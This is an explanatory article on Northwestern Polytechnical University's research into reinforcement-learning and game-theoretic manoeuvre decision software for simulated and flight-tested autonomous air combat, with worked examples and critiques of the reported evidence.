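# Northwestern Polytechnical University's research on AI decision-making for autonomous air combat

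## The university, the air combat problem and the methods

Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU), an engineering university in Xi'an, China, study software that chooses manoeuvres for combat aircraft in simulated fights. The software takes in data about its own aircraft and its opponent, picks a manoeuvre, and repeats this until the fight ends. Many of the recent studies use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Others use game theory or older optimisation techniques. The aircraft is typically an unmanned combat aerial vehicle (UCAV), a drone built to carry and use weapons.

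### NPU and its laboratories

Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU) belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and concentrates on aeronautics, astronautics and marine engineering. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a common name for seven universities under the ministry with roots in the arms industry. NPU traces its origins to a national engineering institute in the north-west, an aeronautics institute from eastern China and the air force engineering department of an academy in Harbin that belonged to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. That department moved to Xi'an in 1970, after relations with the Soviet Union had deteriorated.

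The university built its national drone laboratory with a Chengdu aircraft design institute and the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, according to a May 2025 profile by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force. The university's *Institute of Aerospace Structures* lists a laboratory in the School of Astronautics for "Combat Simulation and Performance Evaluation", which is part of a defence key laboratory for aircraft flight dynamics. It is unclear from the name what kind of combat the laboratory simulates. It could involve missiles as easily as fighters, because the same institute teaches missile design.

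### Who does the research

Several NPU schools publish on air combat, often with industry partners. Electronics researchers have done so since at least 2007, when Zhong, Tong and colleagues in NPU's Department of Electronic Information published *Sequential maneuvering decisions based on multi-stage influence diagram in air combat*. They modelled a fight as a chain of choices in an influence diagram, a network that links decisions, uncertain events and payoffs. Li Bo's group, in today's School of Electronics and Information, has turned to neural networks. *Intelligent aircraft maneuvering decision based on CNN*, by Li, Liang and colleagues, uses a convolutional network, a design best known from image recognition, to select manoeuvres. Li Bo also lists an affiliation with a data-link laboratory of CETC, the state-owned military electronics company. Data links are the radio connections aircraft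 use to share what their sensors detect.

Yang Qiming and Zhang Jiandong are the NPU authors a newcomer is likely to meet first. *Maneuver Decision of UAV in Short-Range Air Combat*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, applied deep reinforcement learning to close combat and has 209 citations on the university's research portal. Zhou Deyun began publishing on air combat earlier. *A review of autonomous maneuver decision methods for unmanned combat aerial vehicle* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2002 article by Zhou, in NPU's own journal, on choosing tactical manoeuvres with a genetic algorithm, and a 2020 study by Zhou, Yang Zhen and others on learning to fight when the aircraft's observations contain errors.

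The School of Automation approaches the subject from flight control. In *深度确定性策略梯度和预测相结合的无人机空战决策研究*, Li Yongfeng, Lyu Yongxi and colleagues (李, 吕 and colleagues, 2023) pair reinforcement learning with a forecast of the enemy's next manoeuvre. Two of the four authors also work in a Shaanxi provincial laboratory for flight control and simulation. The national and provincial natural science foundations and China's Aeronautical Science Foundation funded the research. Other members of the school worked with colleagues at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics on *基于强化学习的多机协同超视距空战决策算法* (王, 龚 and colleagues), which studies several drones fighting together at long range. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) again combines prediction of the opponent with learned tactics.

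Aeronautics and astronautics staff have written surveys of the field with aircraft and missile designers. *A survey of deep reinforcement learning technologies for intelligent air combat*, by Li, Lian and colleagues (2025), has four authors from the School of Aeronautics, one each from Cybersecurity and from Electronics and Information, and one from the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute, which is part of the state aircraft maker AVIC. The School of Astronautics worked with the institute in Luoyang that develops air-to-air missiles on *Status and Prospect on Deep Reinforcement Learning Decision-Making Methods*, by 张, 涂 and colleagues (2024). Yu Dengxiu works at a separate Institute of Optoelectronics and Intelligence, and Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Dengxiu Yu, Professor* lists Yu's research interests as game theory, distributed air defence and swarm control.

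Engineers from these organisations have published together, but co-authorship is not evidence that a Chengdu aircraft or a Luoyang missile uses the software.

### The manoeuvre decision

A manoeuvre decision is the repeated choice of how the aircraft should move next, given its own state and its opponent's. The difficulty changes with the distance between the two aircraft.

In a dogfight, which is combat within visual range, each side tries to point its aircraft's nose and weapons at the other while staying out of the other's line of fire. The best position is usually behind the opponent. A hard turn towards that position brings the nose round quickly but loses speed, and a slow aircraft has fewer options a few seconds later. A pilot can dive to turn height into speed, or climb to turn speed into height, so a move that looks like a retreat may win the fight. The opponent is making the same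 calculations, and its next move is unknown. Yang and colleagues call autonomous manoeuvre decision a bottleneck for drones fighting crewed aircraft, and they attribute the difficulty to the enemy's fast and uncertain movements.

In beyond-visual-range combat, aircraft detect opponents with sensors and attack them with long-range missiles. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, describe this as the dominant form of modern air warfare and attribute the change to better airborne sensors and longer-ranged missiles. Turning tightly matters less than it does at close range. The aircraft has to decide when to close in, fire and turn away, and the target may have time to outrun or outmanoeuvre a missile before it arrives. A simulation therefore has to model more than flight, and 王 and colleagues added models of the zone each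 radar can cover and the zone in which a missile can reach its target. Information is also less complete, since an opponent's position may be unknown when it is outside radar coverage.

Mathematically, either kind of duel resembles a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. In such a game, whether a manoeuvre is good depends on the opponent's reply.

### Why rules and optimisation struggle

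The oldest way to automate these choices is to write down what an expert would do. An expert system stores rules such as "if the opponent is behind and close, break hard towards it". Luo and colleagues say such systems are fast in the situations they were built for and make decisions that an engineer can trace. They object that pilots find it hard to put what they know into rules, that the rule base becomes unmanageable as the fight grows more complicated, and that the system does not learn from its defeats. 冯, 陈 and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, similarly argue in *知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计* (2024) that rule-based strategies depend heavily on expert knowledge and on the scenario.

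A program can instead compute a good move afresh each time. In a differential game, the programmer describes both aircraft with equations of motion, and the program solves for each aircraft's best continuous control against the other's best. The answer is precise and easy to interpret, but Luo and colleagues judge the calculation too heavy for use in flight, suited only to simple encounters and limited in handling uncertainty. A genetic algorithm starts from a population of candidate manoeuvres, scores them, recombines the better ones and repeats. It must search again in each new situation, and the designer must first supply a formula for how good a position is. In the same review, however, Luo and colleagues rate swarm algorithms, which move many candidate solutions through the space of possibilities together, as suitable for real-time decisions.

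Luo and colleagues also report simulated one-against-one fights from fixed starting positions. They compare a matrix game with HAMXCS and PPO. The matrix game tabulates the payoff for each combination of the two sides' moves, HAMXCS learns explicit rules, and PPO is a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Own aircraft survived | Opponent survived | Average time per decision |
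|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 37.0% | 58.2% | 82.16 ms |
| HAMXCS | 87.3% | 10.9% | 1.43 ms |
| PPO | 92.9% | 6.2% | 0.78 ms |

PPO decided about a hundred times faster than the matrix game and survived far more often, though the quality of its moves probably mattered as well as its speed. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers about 25 metres in 82 milliseconds, which is a small distance in a dogfight. However, the matrix game's decision times had a standard deviation of 136 milliseconds, so some decisions took much longer. Fixed starting positions may also favour a learned method, which can specialise in the openings it has practised. HAMXCS came close to PPO while keeping its rules explicit, so in this test the gap between learning and not learning is much larger than the gap between a neural network and a set of learned rules.

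This comparison comes from researchers outside NPU. *Tactical Coordination-Based Decision Making for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles Maneuvering* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group, lists their address as the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, in the same city as NPU.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning does most of the calculation before the fight. The *state* is the information the program has at a given moment, such as the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft. An *action* is either a named manoeuvre from a fixed library or a continuous command to turn, climb or accelerate. The *reward* is a number the program receives after each action, positive for progress and negative for setbacks. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training improves this rule.

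The program does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

In an invented example with three steps and γ = 0.9, a drone can turn hard towards its opponent at once, which improves its angle but loses speed, for rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Or it can climb first, giving up some angle, and come down behind the opponent, for rewards of −1, 0 and 10. The hard turn is worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 3.9. The climb is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1, so a well-trained policy climbs, even though the first reward is negative. With γ = 0.5 the totals become 3.5 and 1.5, and the same drone should turn. What counts as good flying therefore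 depends on the rewards and discount the designer chooses, and if the rewards are badly chosen, a program can earn a high total without fighting well. Luo and colleagues list the lack of any common standard for designing rewards as a weakness of reinforcement learning.

In a real fight the rewards depend on what the opponent does, so the program uses the average total reward it can expect. A neural network replaces a table of states and actions, which would be impossibly large. 张 and colleagues divide the algorithms into value-based and policy-based methods. In value-based methods, the network estimates the discounted sum of rewards for each available action, and the program chooses the action with the highest estimate. In policy-based methods, training adjusts the policy directly. Many algorithms combine the two, using one network to select actions and another to evaluate them.

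The training opponent matters as much as the algorithm. A policy trained only against an enemy flying in a straight line learns to beat only that kind of enemy. Researchers can use a scripted opponent or one that learns, as 李 and colleagues did by giving theirs its own reinforcement learning program. Researchers can also use self-play, in which the program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so that its opponent improves as it does. Even then, the program has practised only against the styles of fighting that arose in training.

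### What the researchers want, and what stands in the way

Two surveys with NPU authors set out the purpose of this work. *A survey of air combat artificial intelligence* (2021), by Sun, Yang and colleagues from AVIC, NPU and the Harbin Institute of Technology, presents AI as part of the next stage in the development of fighter aircraft, after mechanisation and the spread of information technology. It suggests that combining AI with air combat "might potentially dominate the next generation of air operation". The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, who include a co-author from AVIC's Chengdu institute, is narrower. Citing what they call the urgent needs of intelligent air combat, they review the main deep reinforcement learning algorithms and aim to guide people developing such algorithms. They expect research to move from one-against-one fights to combat between groups.

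These statements of intent leave little doubt that the researchers have real aircraft in mind, but they don't show how close the software is to flying one. The five obstacles that Sun and colleagues name are more informative on that question: uncertainty, safety, interpretability, transferability and coordination.

Uncertainty arises because sensors err and the enemy hides its intentions. Safety is a problem for methods that learn from mistakes, because a real aircraft cannot crash repeatedly during training as a simulated one can. Interpretability suffers when a neural network replaces written rules. An engineer can find the rule that made an expert system turn left, but can inspect only a large set of numbers in a neural network. Coordination gets harder very quickly as aircraft join. If each drone can choose from seven manoeuvres at each step, a formation of four has 7⁴, or 2,401, possible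 combinations, before counting the enemy's replies.

The reviewers disagree about transferability, the ability of a policy to work outside the conditions in which it was trained. Luo and colleagues list good generalisation as a strength of deep reinforcement learning and poor generalisation as a weakness of older, simpler reinforcement learning. 冯 and colleagues say that learned strategies in general transfer poorly. NPU's astronautics group seems closer to the second view, since 张 and colleagues name decision-making that generalises to complex scenarios as one of three directions for future research, along with group combat and efficient decisions over wide areas and long periods. The pessimists have the better case, because a network can cope with states that lie between those it has seen and still fail against an unfamiliar opponent or in an aircraft that handles differently from the simulated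 one.

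## Simulated one-against-one combat at close range

NPU's main reinforcement learning studies of dogfighting date from 2020 to 2025. Over that period, the opponents became harder to beat, progressing from targets that follow fixed policies to programs that learn and people flying in a simulator. The abstracts contain few numbers, and only the 2025 abstract includes a win rate.

### How a deep Q-network learns

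Yang and colleagues used a deep Q-network for their 2020 study of close combat. "Q" is the usual symbol for an action's value, meaning the discounted reward it should bring if the best available actions follow. The network's first estimates are close to random. The program then tries a manoeuvre, receives a reward, and moves its estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × (highest estimated value in the new state)

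In an invented example, the network estimates the value of a hard right turn at 5. The program makes the turn, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the best manoeuvre has an estimated value of 6. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training raises the estimate of 5 slightly. Over many fights, these updates raise the estimated values of moves that lead to winning positions.

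Training a program takes a lot of computation when it must learn about a large range of positions, speeds and headings. Yang and colleagues therefore used a phased method they called "basic-confrontation", in which the program progressed from simple situations to complex ones, as a human learner would. They accepted a suboptimal policy to shorten the training. They then simulated fights against targets with different manoeuvre policies and concluded that the program had learned to defeat its opponent.

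### The multi-step and double variants

Li Yongfeng, a doctoral student at NPU, and colleagues used a deep Q-network to control a more detailed simulated aircraft in *Maneuver decision of UCAV in air combat based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), published in Chinese. Their model had six degrees of freedom, covering the aircraft's movement in three dimensions and its rotation about three axes. A simpler model with three degrees of freedom treats the aircraft as a moving point and typically leaves out much of what it takes to roll or pitch into a turn. The group trained the drone in progressively harder stages and scored its positions partly by the zone in which its missile could reach the target.

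Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) changed the learning method in the group's next paper, *Autonomous maneuver decision-making for a UCAV in short-range aerial combat*. They used a multi-step double deep Q-network, which addresses two weaknesses of the basic deep Q-network.

The "double" part reduces overestimation. Suppose three manoeuvres are each really worth 6, but the network estimates them at 5, 6 and 7. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate, 7, enters the target. The error then spreads back to earlier moves, so the program may steer towards a position that is worse than estimated. A double deep Q-network uses one version of the network to pick the manoeuvre and another to value it. If the second version values the chosen manoeuvre at 5.8, the target uses 5.8. The correction is only partial because both versions learn from much the same fights.

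The "multi-step" part speeds up learning. With a one-step target, the value of a win moves back by one decision at a time, which is slow if a fight contains hundreds of decisions. A three-step target uses three observed rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ × (highest estimated value three steps later)

Earlier moves therefore get credit for a late success sooner. But a good first move can look bad if the program followed it with two poor ones while experimenting.

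Li and colleagues found that their version trained much faster and estimated the target value more accurately. These improvements in learning don't necessarily make the program better at combat. The researchers designed 27 basic actions for the drone by varying its flight path angle, roll angle and speed. Three settings for each would give 27 combinations.

### Predicting the opponent and playing against oneself

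A deep Q-network reacts to the opponent's current position. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) added a prediction of the opponent's next manoeuvre in *UAV's air combat decision-making based on deep deterministic policy gradient and prediction*, the study introduced earlier under its Chinese title. The opponent used a deep Q-network to choose from a library of manoeuvres. A separate neural network on the drone's side predicted that choice, and the drone's policy took in both the prediction and the positions of the two aircraft. The drone used deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that can produce continuous commands, such as an exact roll angle, whereas a deep Q-network has to pick from a list.

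According to Li and colleagues, predicting the enemy's manoeuvres made the learned policy more effective. This is plausible, since a pilot who knows the enemy is about to break left can start turning early. But the predictor had a fairly easy task if it learned from the same opponent it later faced, and that opponent chose from a fixed library of manoeuvres. A real pilot can fly a manoeuvre that isn't in the library, or start one and switch to another to mislead the predictor.

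*Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning* (Yang, Shan and Zhang, 2025) is the most ambitious of the close-range studies. Yang Mengchao and Zhang Weiwei work in NPU's School of Aeronautics, and Shan Shengzhe belongs to PLA Unit 93995. They modelled an F-16, an American fighter with openly available aerodynamic data, and trained their program through self-play. Its network has a form of memory, so it can use the recent course of the fight as well as the current moment. Training also included expert strategies, a curriculum of increasing difficulty and "curiosity" rewards, which encourage a program to explore unfamiliar situations.

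Yang, Shan and Zhang reported that their program won more than 90% of its fights against programs trained with classical single-agent methods. It also won more than 75% of the time on average against people using a simulator with a three-dimensional display. The researchers found that its flight paths were close to the strategies of human pilots and suggested using it in pilot training.

The table sets out what the abstracts contain about each experiment.

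| Study | Aircraft model | Choices open to the program | Opponent | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | Motion model, detail not given | Not listed | Targets with different manoeuvre policies | Defeating the opponent: achieved, no win rate |
| Li Yongfeng's group, 2021 | Six degrees of freedom | Selected combat manoeuvres | Not described | Reaching a dominant position: "quickly", no figure |
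| Li Yongfeng's group, 2022 | Six degrees of freedom | 27 basic actions | Not described | Training speed and accuracy of value estimates: both better, no win rate |
| Li Yongfeng's group, 2023 | Six degrees of freedom | Not listed | A deep Q-network with a manoeuvre library | Effectiveness with prediction: improved, no figure |
| Yang, Shan and Zhang, 2025 | F-16, six degrees of freedom | Not listed | Single-agent programs; people in a simulator | Wins: over 90% against programs, over 75% against people |

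### What a simulated win rate can show

Suppose a program wins 90 of 100 simulated fights. Its long-run win rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 90%, because 100 fights are only a sample. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range for the long-run rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 83% to 94%. If the program won 900 of 1,000 fights, the interval would narrow to about 88% to 92%. Fights between programs are quick to simulate, so researchers can easily run more of them to reduce this kind of uncertainty. Fights against people take longer to collect. If the program won 15 of 20, or 75%, the interval would be about 53% to 89%. The 2025 result is therefore hard to interpret without the number of human fights, which the abstract does not give. Repeated fights against the same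 person also provide less information than the formula assumes.

These intervals apply only to the opponent the program fought. A program can win almost every fight against a scripted opponent by exploiting a single flaw, such as always turning the same way when someone is behind it. A fairer test uses opponents the program has not fought before. Researchers outside NPU did this in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024). Their double deep Q-network won 85.75% of its fights against the scripted opponent from training, and they then tested it against unfamiliar ones.

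Self-play partly addresses the same problem. NPU researchers said they used it in an earlier paper on close combat, *基于自博弈深度强化学习的空战智能决策方法*, because strong opponents are difficult to construct. However, as in rock, paper, scissors, program A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. A program that beats its own earlier versions and several older methods can therefore still lose to a new opponent.

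The fights against humans are better evidence because people can change tactics when something fails. But they are hard to interpret without knowing who the people were and how much they had practiced with the simulator. A result of 75% against experienced fighter pilots would be far more impressive than the same result against students.

#### Information and flight physics

A simulator can give the program the opponent's exact position, speed and heading at every step, but real sensors have blind spots, which the opponent tries to get into. In 2021 and 2023, Li Yongfeng's group set out to handle uncertainty about what the opponent will do next, which is a different problem from not knowing exactly where it is.

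Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) directly addressed incomplete information in *Autonomous decision-making in close-range game under imperfect information for unmanned aerial vehicles*. The team, from NPU, the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center and Beihang University, added a model that predicts the target's path. They trained the drone's decision-making with EfficientZero, an algorithm designed to learn from relatively little experience. Their treatment of information was more realistic than in Li Yongfeng's papers, but their aircraft model had only three degrees of freedom, which made the flight physics simpler.

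A flight model with six degrees of freedom can still be unrealistic. Dogfights often end up in hard turns at low speed, where airflow is difficult to model, so the results depend on how well the aerodynamic data describe the aircraft in those conditions. Control delays, gusts and differences between individual aircraft can also make a manoeuvre that works in the simulator fail in flight. A learning program may be especially vulnerable because it will use an error in the physics if the error helps it to win.

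#### Rewards and repeatability

Programs rarely win early in training, so researchers reward progress towards winning. In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues assessed the situation by angles, altitudes, missile performance and other factors. The winning side usually scores better on these measures, but a program can also earn reward by holding a good position without ever firing. Reaching a dominant position is therefore a weaker result than winning the fight. NPU researchers narrowed this gap in *Autonomous Maneuver Decision of Air Combat* by simulating the missile's motion as well as the aircraft's, which in principle lets them score a shot by whether it hits.

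None of the five abstracts in the table mentions released code. Without the simulator, opponents and starting positions, another group can rebuild the method but cannot check the result exactly. It also cannot rank the NPU programs against each other, because a 90% win rate in one simulator may be easier to achieve than 60% in another.

The AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held in August 2020, avoided some of these problems. Eight teams entered, and the winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. It won all five fights without being hit, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, but Heron's program had already beaten programs written by other developers. A similar contest between the NPU programs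 would be more informative than another win rate from each group's own simulator.

### Flight tests in China and the United States

A Chinese team outside NPU moved from simulation to real aircraft. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues flew two small fixed-wing drones against each other, one controlled by onboard software and the other by a human pilot on the ground (*Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Huang Jiangtao of the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a PLA research institute in Sichuan, led the project.

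The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* gives the fullest press account of the fight. The human moved first, but the software countered and settled close behind the human's drone. The human then dived, apparently to lure the pursuer into the ground, and the software waited for the drone to pull up. Other tricks failed, including a sudden slow-down and change of course to make the pursuer overshoot. After about 90 seconds, the team stopped the fight because the human could not get away.

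This is stronger evidence than a simulation that learned decisions can work in real air, with real delays and a small onboard computer. Because the two press accounts describe only one fight, they are weak evidence of how often the software would win. Neither mentions a simulated hit, so the victory seems to consist of staying behind the other drone. A pilot on the ground cannot feel the aircraft's acceleration and may have a poorer view than a pilot in a cockpit. According to the South China Morning Post, the software used data from onboard sensors or from the ground, so it is unclear how much of the search for the opponent it did itself.

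Huang's team acknowledged that limited computing power on an aircraft can badly reduce performance, and that the open air is less predictable than a mathematical model. The software still needed training on a large computer on the ground. The team had kept the software's decision-making separate from any particular aircraft's hardware, and believed this would let it fly almost any PLA fighter. That claim goes well beyond what the test supports, because a heavy jet turns, accelerates and loses speed differently from a small drone, and a manoeuvre that is safe for the drone may be a mistake for the jet.

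The US tests used the X-62A, a full-sized F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. In December 2022 it flew combat drills against computer-generated targets, with a human pilot on board to oversee the software. In 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Japanese trade site drone.jp describes a cautious build-up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft closed to within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour.

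The safety pilots did not have to take over from the software during the X-62A's 21 test flights, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. The Air Force would not say who won the dogfights. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned software can control a fighter safely near another aircraft, but almost no evidence about whether it fights better than a pilot. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, but went from installing the AI to the first dogfight against a human in less than a year.

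No NPU group appears to have published a flight test of its own air combat software, though NPU researchers wrote the 2025 study of imperfect information with Zhou Pan and Huang Jiangtao, who both worked on such a test, the Chinese drone dogfight. The closest published flight with an NPU co-author tested flight control. *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle* (Quan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the elevator and thrust of a scaled model aircraft. The network had no opponent and did not have to choose tactics, but it did have to transfer from simulator to aircraft, as air combat software would. The team considered its performance a preliminary success.

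Researchers from NPU and the Chinese Flight Test Establishment write in *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025) that most achievements in aviation AI remain laboratory proofs of concept without thorough validation in real flight, and that models transfer poorly between types of aircraft. Their review is less reliable on the American tests, as it credits the X-62A with outperforming human pilots, a result the Air Force has not announced. For China, they propose ground simulation followed by flights in a specially equipped test aircraft, with human supervision at first and fixed limits on speed, height and other flight conditions. They consider the country's existing test equipment good enough to begin.

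## Longer ranges, several aircraft and game theory

Air combat usually begins before the pilots can see each other, even if it ends in a dogfight. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023), in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, write that this opening phase is often the most critical because it can give one side an advantage later. Their program for the Brazilian Air Force's simulator chooses among six tactics: patrol, commit to a target, abort, break away from an incoming missile, fire, and support a missile already in flight.

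### What changes beyond visual range

The last of those tactics creates a trade-off between attacking and staying safe. After firing, an aircraft helps guide its missile until the missile's own seeker takes over, so it must keep tracking the target, which may have fired a missile of its own. Turning away early is safer but makes a hit less likely.

Rewards are also sparse and delayed, which *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes to the long time between missile launch and hit. Suppose a program makes one decision per second and earns a reward of 10 when its missile hits 40 seconds after launch. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward is worth only 10 × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.15, at launch. With 0.99, it is worth about 6.7. A higher discount factor preserves more of the reward's value but doesn't show which of the 40 decisions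 earned it. The paper addresses the problem by constraining missile launches with rules written by experts.

The program also has to make continuous choices about turning and climbing while deciding whether to fire one of its few missiles, which is a yes-or-no choice. Zhang Yuhe, Yang Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Air combat joint strategy learning based on a dual-loop framework*, say that traditional methods don't combine the two well. They use hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at some other goal, so the program can learn from fights it lost.

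In *BVR Sim*, Sun Haocheng (2026) lists partial observation among the main difficulties of long-range combat, along with long sequences of decisions, energy management and limited weapons. Sun trained a policy on a simulated F-16, then had it fly four other aircraft without retraining, after adapting the low-level flight controller to each one. The policy won 45.5% of its fights on average, which isn't necessarily a losing record because a long-range fight can end without a winner. The result suggests that tactics expressed as a desired heading, height and speed can carry over to a new aircraft to some extent, if another program handles the flying. Sun also released the simulator openly, which would let other groups test their programs under the same conditions.

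### Evading a missile

NPU's Yang Zhen and colleagues treated the trade-off between attack and safety as an optimisation problem in *Evasive Maneuver Strategy for UCAV in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat* (2020). As a missile approached, their simulated drone had to make it miss by a wide margin, use little energy, and keep guiding its own missile for as long as possible. These aims conflict because a violent turn widens the miss but uses more energy and shortens the time the drone can guide its missile.

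Adding the three aims into a single score would require the designer to decide in advance how many metres of miss distance a second of guidance is worth. The researchers looked instead for a set of compromises in which no aim can improve without another getting worse, known as Pareto-optimal solutions. Here is an invented example:

| Manoeuvre | Miss distance | Energy used | Guidance time |
|---|---|---|---|
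| A | 300 m | 60% | 4 s |
| B | 150 m | 40% | 9 s |
| C | 140 m | 45% | 8 s |

B is better than C on all three measures, so the algorithm can discard C. It keeps both A and B because neither beats the other on all three. A cautious commander would pick A, and one who most wants the shot to hit would pick B.

Yang Zhen's team searched for such compromises with an evolutionary algorithm, a type of method that includes the genetic algorithms described earlier. They organised the search into three levels based on pilots' tactical experience, and found a set of solutions that all escaped the missile and suited different tactical requirements. This is a useful result about trade-offs, but evading a missile that chases its target is easier than fighting a pilot who can bluff. The method also does not determine who or what would choose among the compromises during a fight.

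Members of the group tried reinforcement learning on the same problem. In *Generation Method of Autonomous Evasive Maneuver Strategy in Air Combat*, Li Lin, Yang Zhen and colleagues point out that combat usually involves several rounds of missile attacks, so a drone's evasive maneuvers should account for later attacks as well as the current one. An aircraft that escapes the first missile with little speed left is an easy target for the second.

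Yang Zhen, Zhou Deyun, Piao Haiyin, Zhang Kai, Kong Weiren and Pan Qian wrote the 2020 evasion paper. NPU's research portal lists the university as the paper's only institution.

### Tactics that emerge from self-play

Piao Haiyin and colleagues wanted a program to find tactics on its own. In *Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Tactics Auto-Generation by Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they argue that pilots have traditionally discovered long-range tactics in actual combat, but rarely get the chance to do so. They trained their program from scratch by self-play, with added rewards for key events in the fight. During training, it developed several tactical behaviours that they considered valuable.

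This tactics paper is only partly linked to NPU. Piao, one of its nine authors, also co-wrote Yang Zhen's evasion paper that year. But Piao and two of the other authors, Sun Zhixiao and Yang Shengqi, also wrote the 2021 survey that lists AVIC and the Harbin Institute of Technology alongside NPU. It is safer to attribute the tactics paper to that network of institutions than to call it an NPU study.

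The next paper, *Multi-agent hierarchical policy gradient for Air Combat Tactics emergence via self-play* (2021), has a firmer connection because Yang Zhen and Zhou Deyun wrote it with Sun Zhixiao and Piao. Their program makes decisions at more than one level, which helps it combine continuous and yes-or-no actions. They reported that it beat the best existing methods in attack and defence and developed new strategies that "surpass the level of experts".

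That last claim needs a test against experts. Two years later, Dantas and colleagues cited Piao's 2020 paper and wrote that, to their knowledge, no study had used deep reinforcement learning with self-play to train a strong program that could face a real pilot in the same simulator. A new tactic may also work only because of an error in the simulated missile.

### Why several aircraft are harder to train

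The problem of shared credit arises when drones are rewarded as a team. Suppose three drones each receive a reward of 10 when one of them shoots down an opponent. If one distracted the opponent, another fired, and the third flew in circles, the reward also trains the third to fly in circles.

One solution is to split the team's value into a sum of individual values. Researchers at Xiamen University and an NPU institute in the Yangtze delta used this approach, called value decomposition, in *UAV Cooperative Air Combat Maneuvering Confrontation Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In its basic form, a two-drone team has the value

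Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂

where Q₁ depends only on the first drone's information and action, and Q₂ only on the second's. Each drone can then improve its own part. But a sum can't represent every kind of teamwork. Imagine that a pincer attack is worth 10 if both drones attack and 0 if either holds back. For the sum to be right, the values for "both attack" and "both hold back" must add up to the same total as the values for the two mixed cases. The first total is 10 and the second is 0, so no choice of Q₁ and Q₂ fits.

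Learning is harder still because the other aircraft keep changing their behaviour. Each drone trains at the same time as its teammates, and in self-play the opponents are learning too. A manoeuvre that worked when the wingman covered the left side may fail once the wingman has learned to go right, which makes the drone's earlier experience misleading.

In *UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision based on multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), Zhang Jiandong, Yang Qiming and colleagues limited this difficulty on the enemy's side by giving the target a fixed library of manoeuvres. That makes cooperation easier to learn but the opponent less realistic. Four of the five authors were at NPU's School of Electronics and Information. The fifth, Lu Yi, appears to have been at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, the other institution listed on the paper.

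More recent studies concentrate on how drones share information. In the 2025 long-range study from Nanjing and NPU introduced earlier, Wang Zhigang and colleagues, including Yin Yi and Liu Xiaoxiong of NPU's School of Automation, used centralised training with distributed execution, in which drones train together and then act separately. In the usual form of this method, the network that evaluates actions during training receives data on what all the drones are doing, so it can distinguish the effects of a teammate's changed behaviour from chance. In flight, each drone uses only its own observations, which matters if the enemy jams the radio links. The team reported effective cooperation in attack and defence, and stable learning.

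*A multi-UAV cooperative air combat decision-making method* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) has five authors, all with posts in NPU's School of Aeronautics. Xie Feng is also at AVIC's Chengdu design institute, and Zhou Pan at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. The team's program combines each drone's partial view into an assessment of the whole fight. It uses attention, a technique that gives some aircraft more weight than others, and a memory of how the fight has developed. Lian and colleagues reported strong coordination in a detailed simulator and said the reasons for decisions were easier to interpret. Attention weights do show which aircraft influenced a calculation, but a large weight on an enemy does not show whether the drone will attack it or avoid it.

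In *Research on Maneuver Decision Algorithm of Multi-UAV*, Huo, Lian and colleagues (2025), including NPU's Zhou Deyun, instead reduce the number of choices by giving each drone four possible intentions: attack, surveillance, support and evasion. The program then matches the intention to a feasible manoeuvre. Four drones have 4⁴, or 256, combinations of intentions, far fewer than the 2,401 combinations in the earlier example with seven manoeuvres. However, a useful tactic may not fit any of the four intentions.

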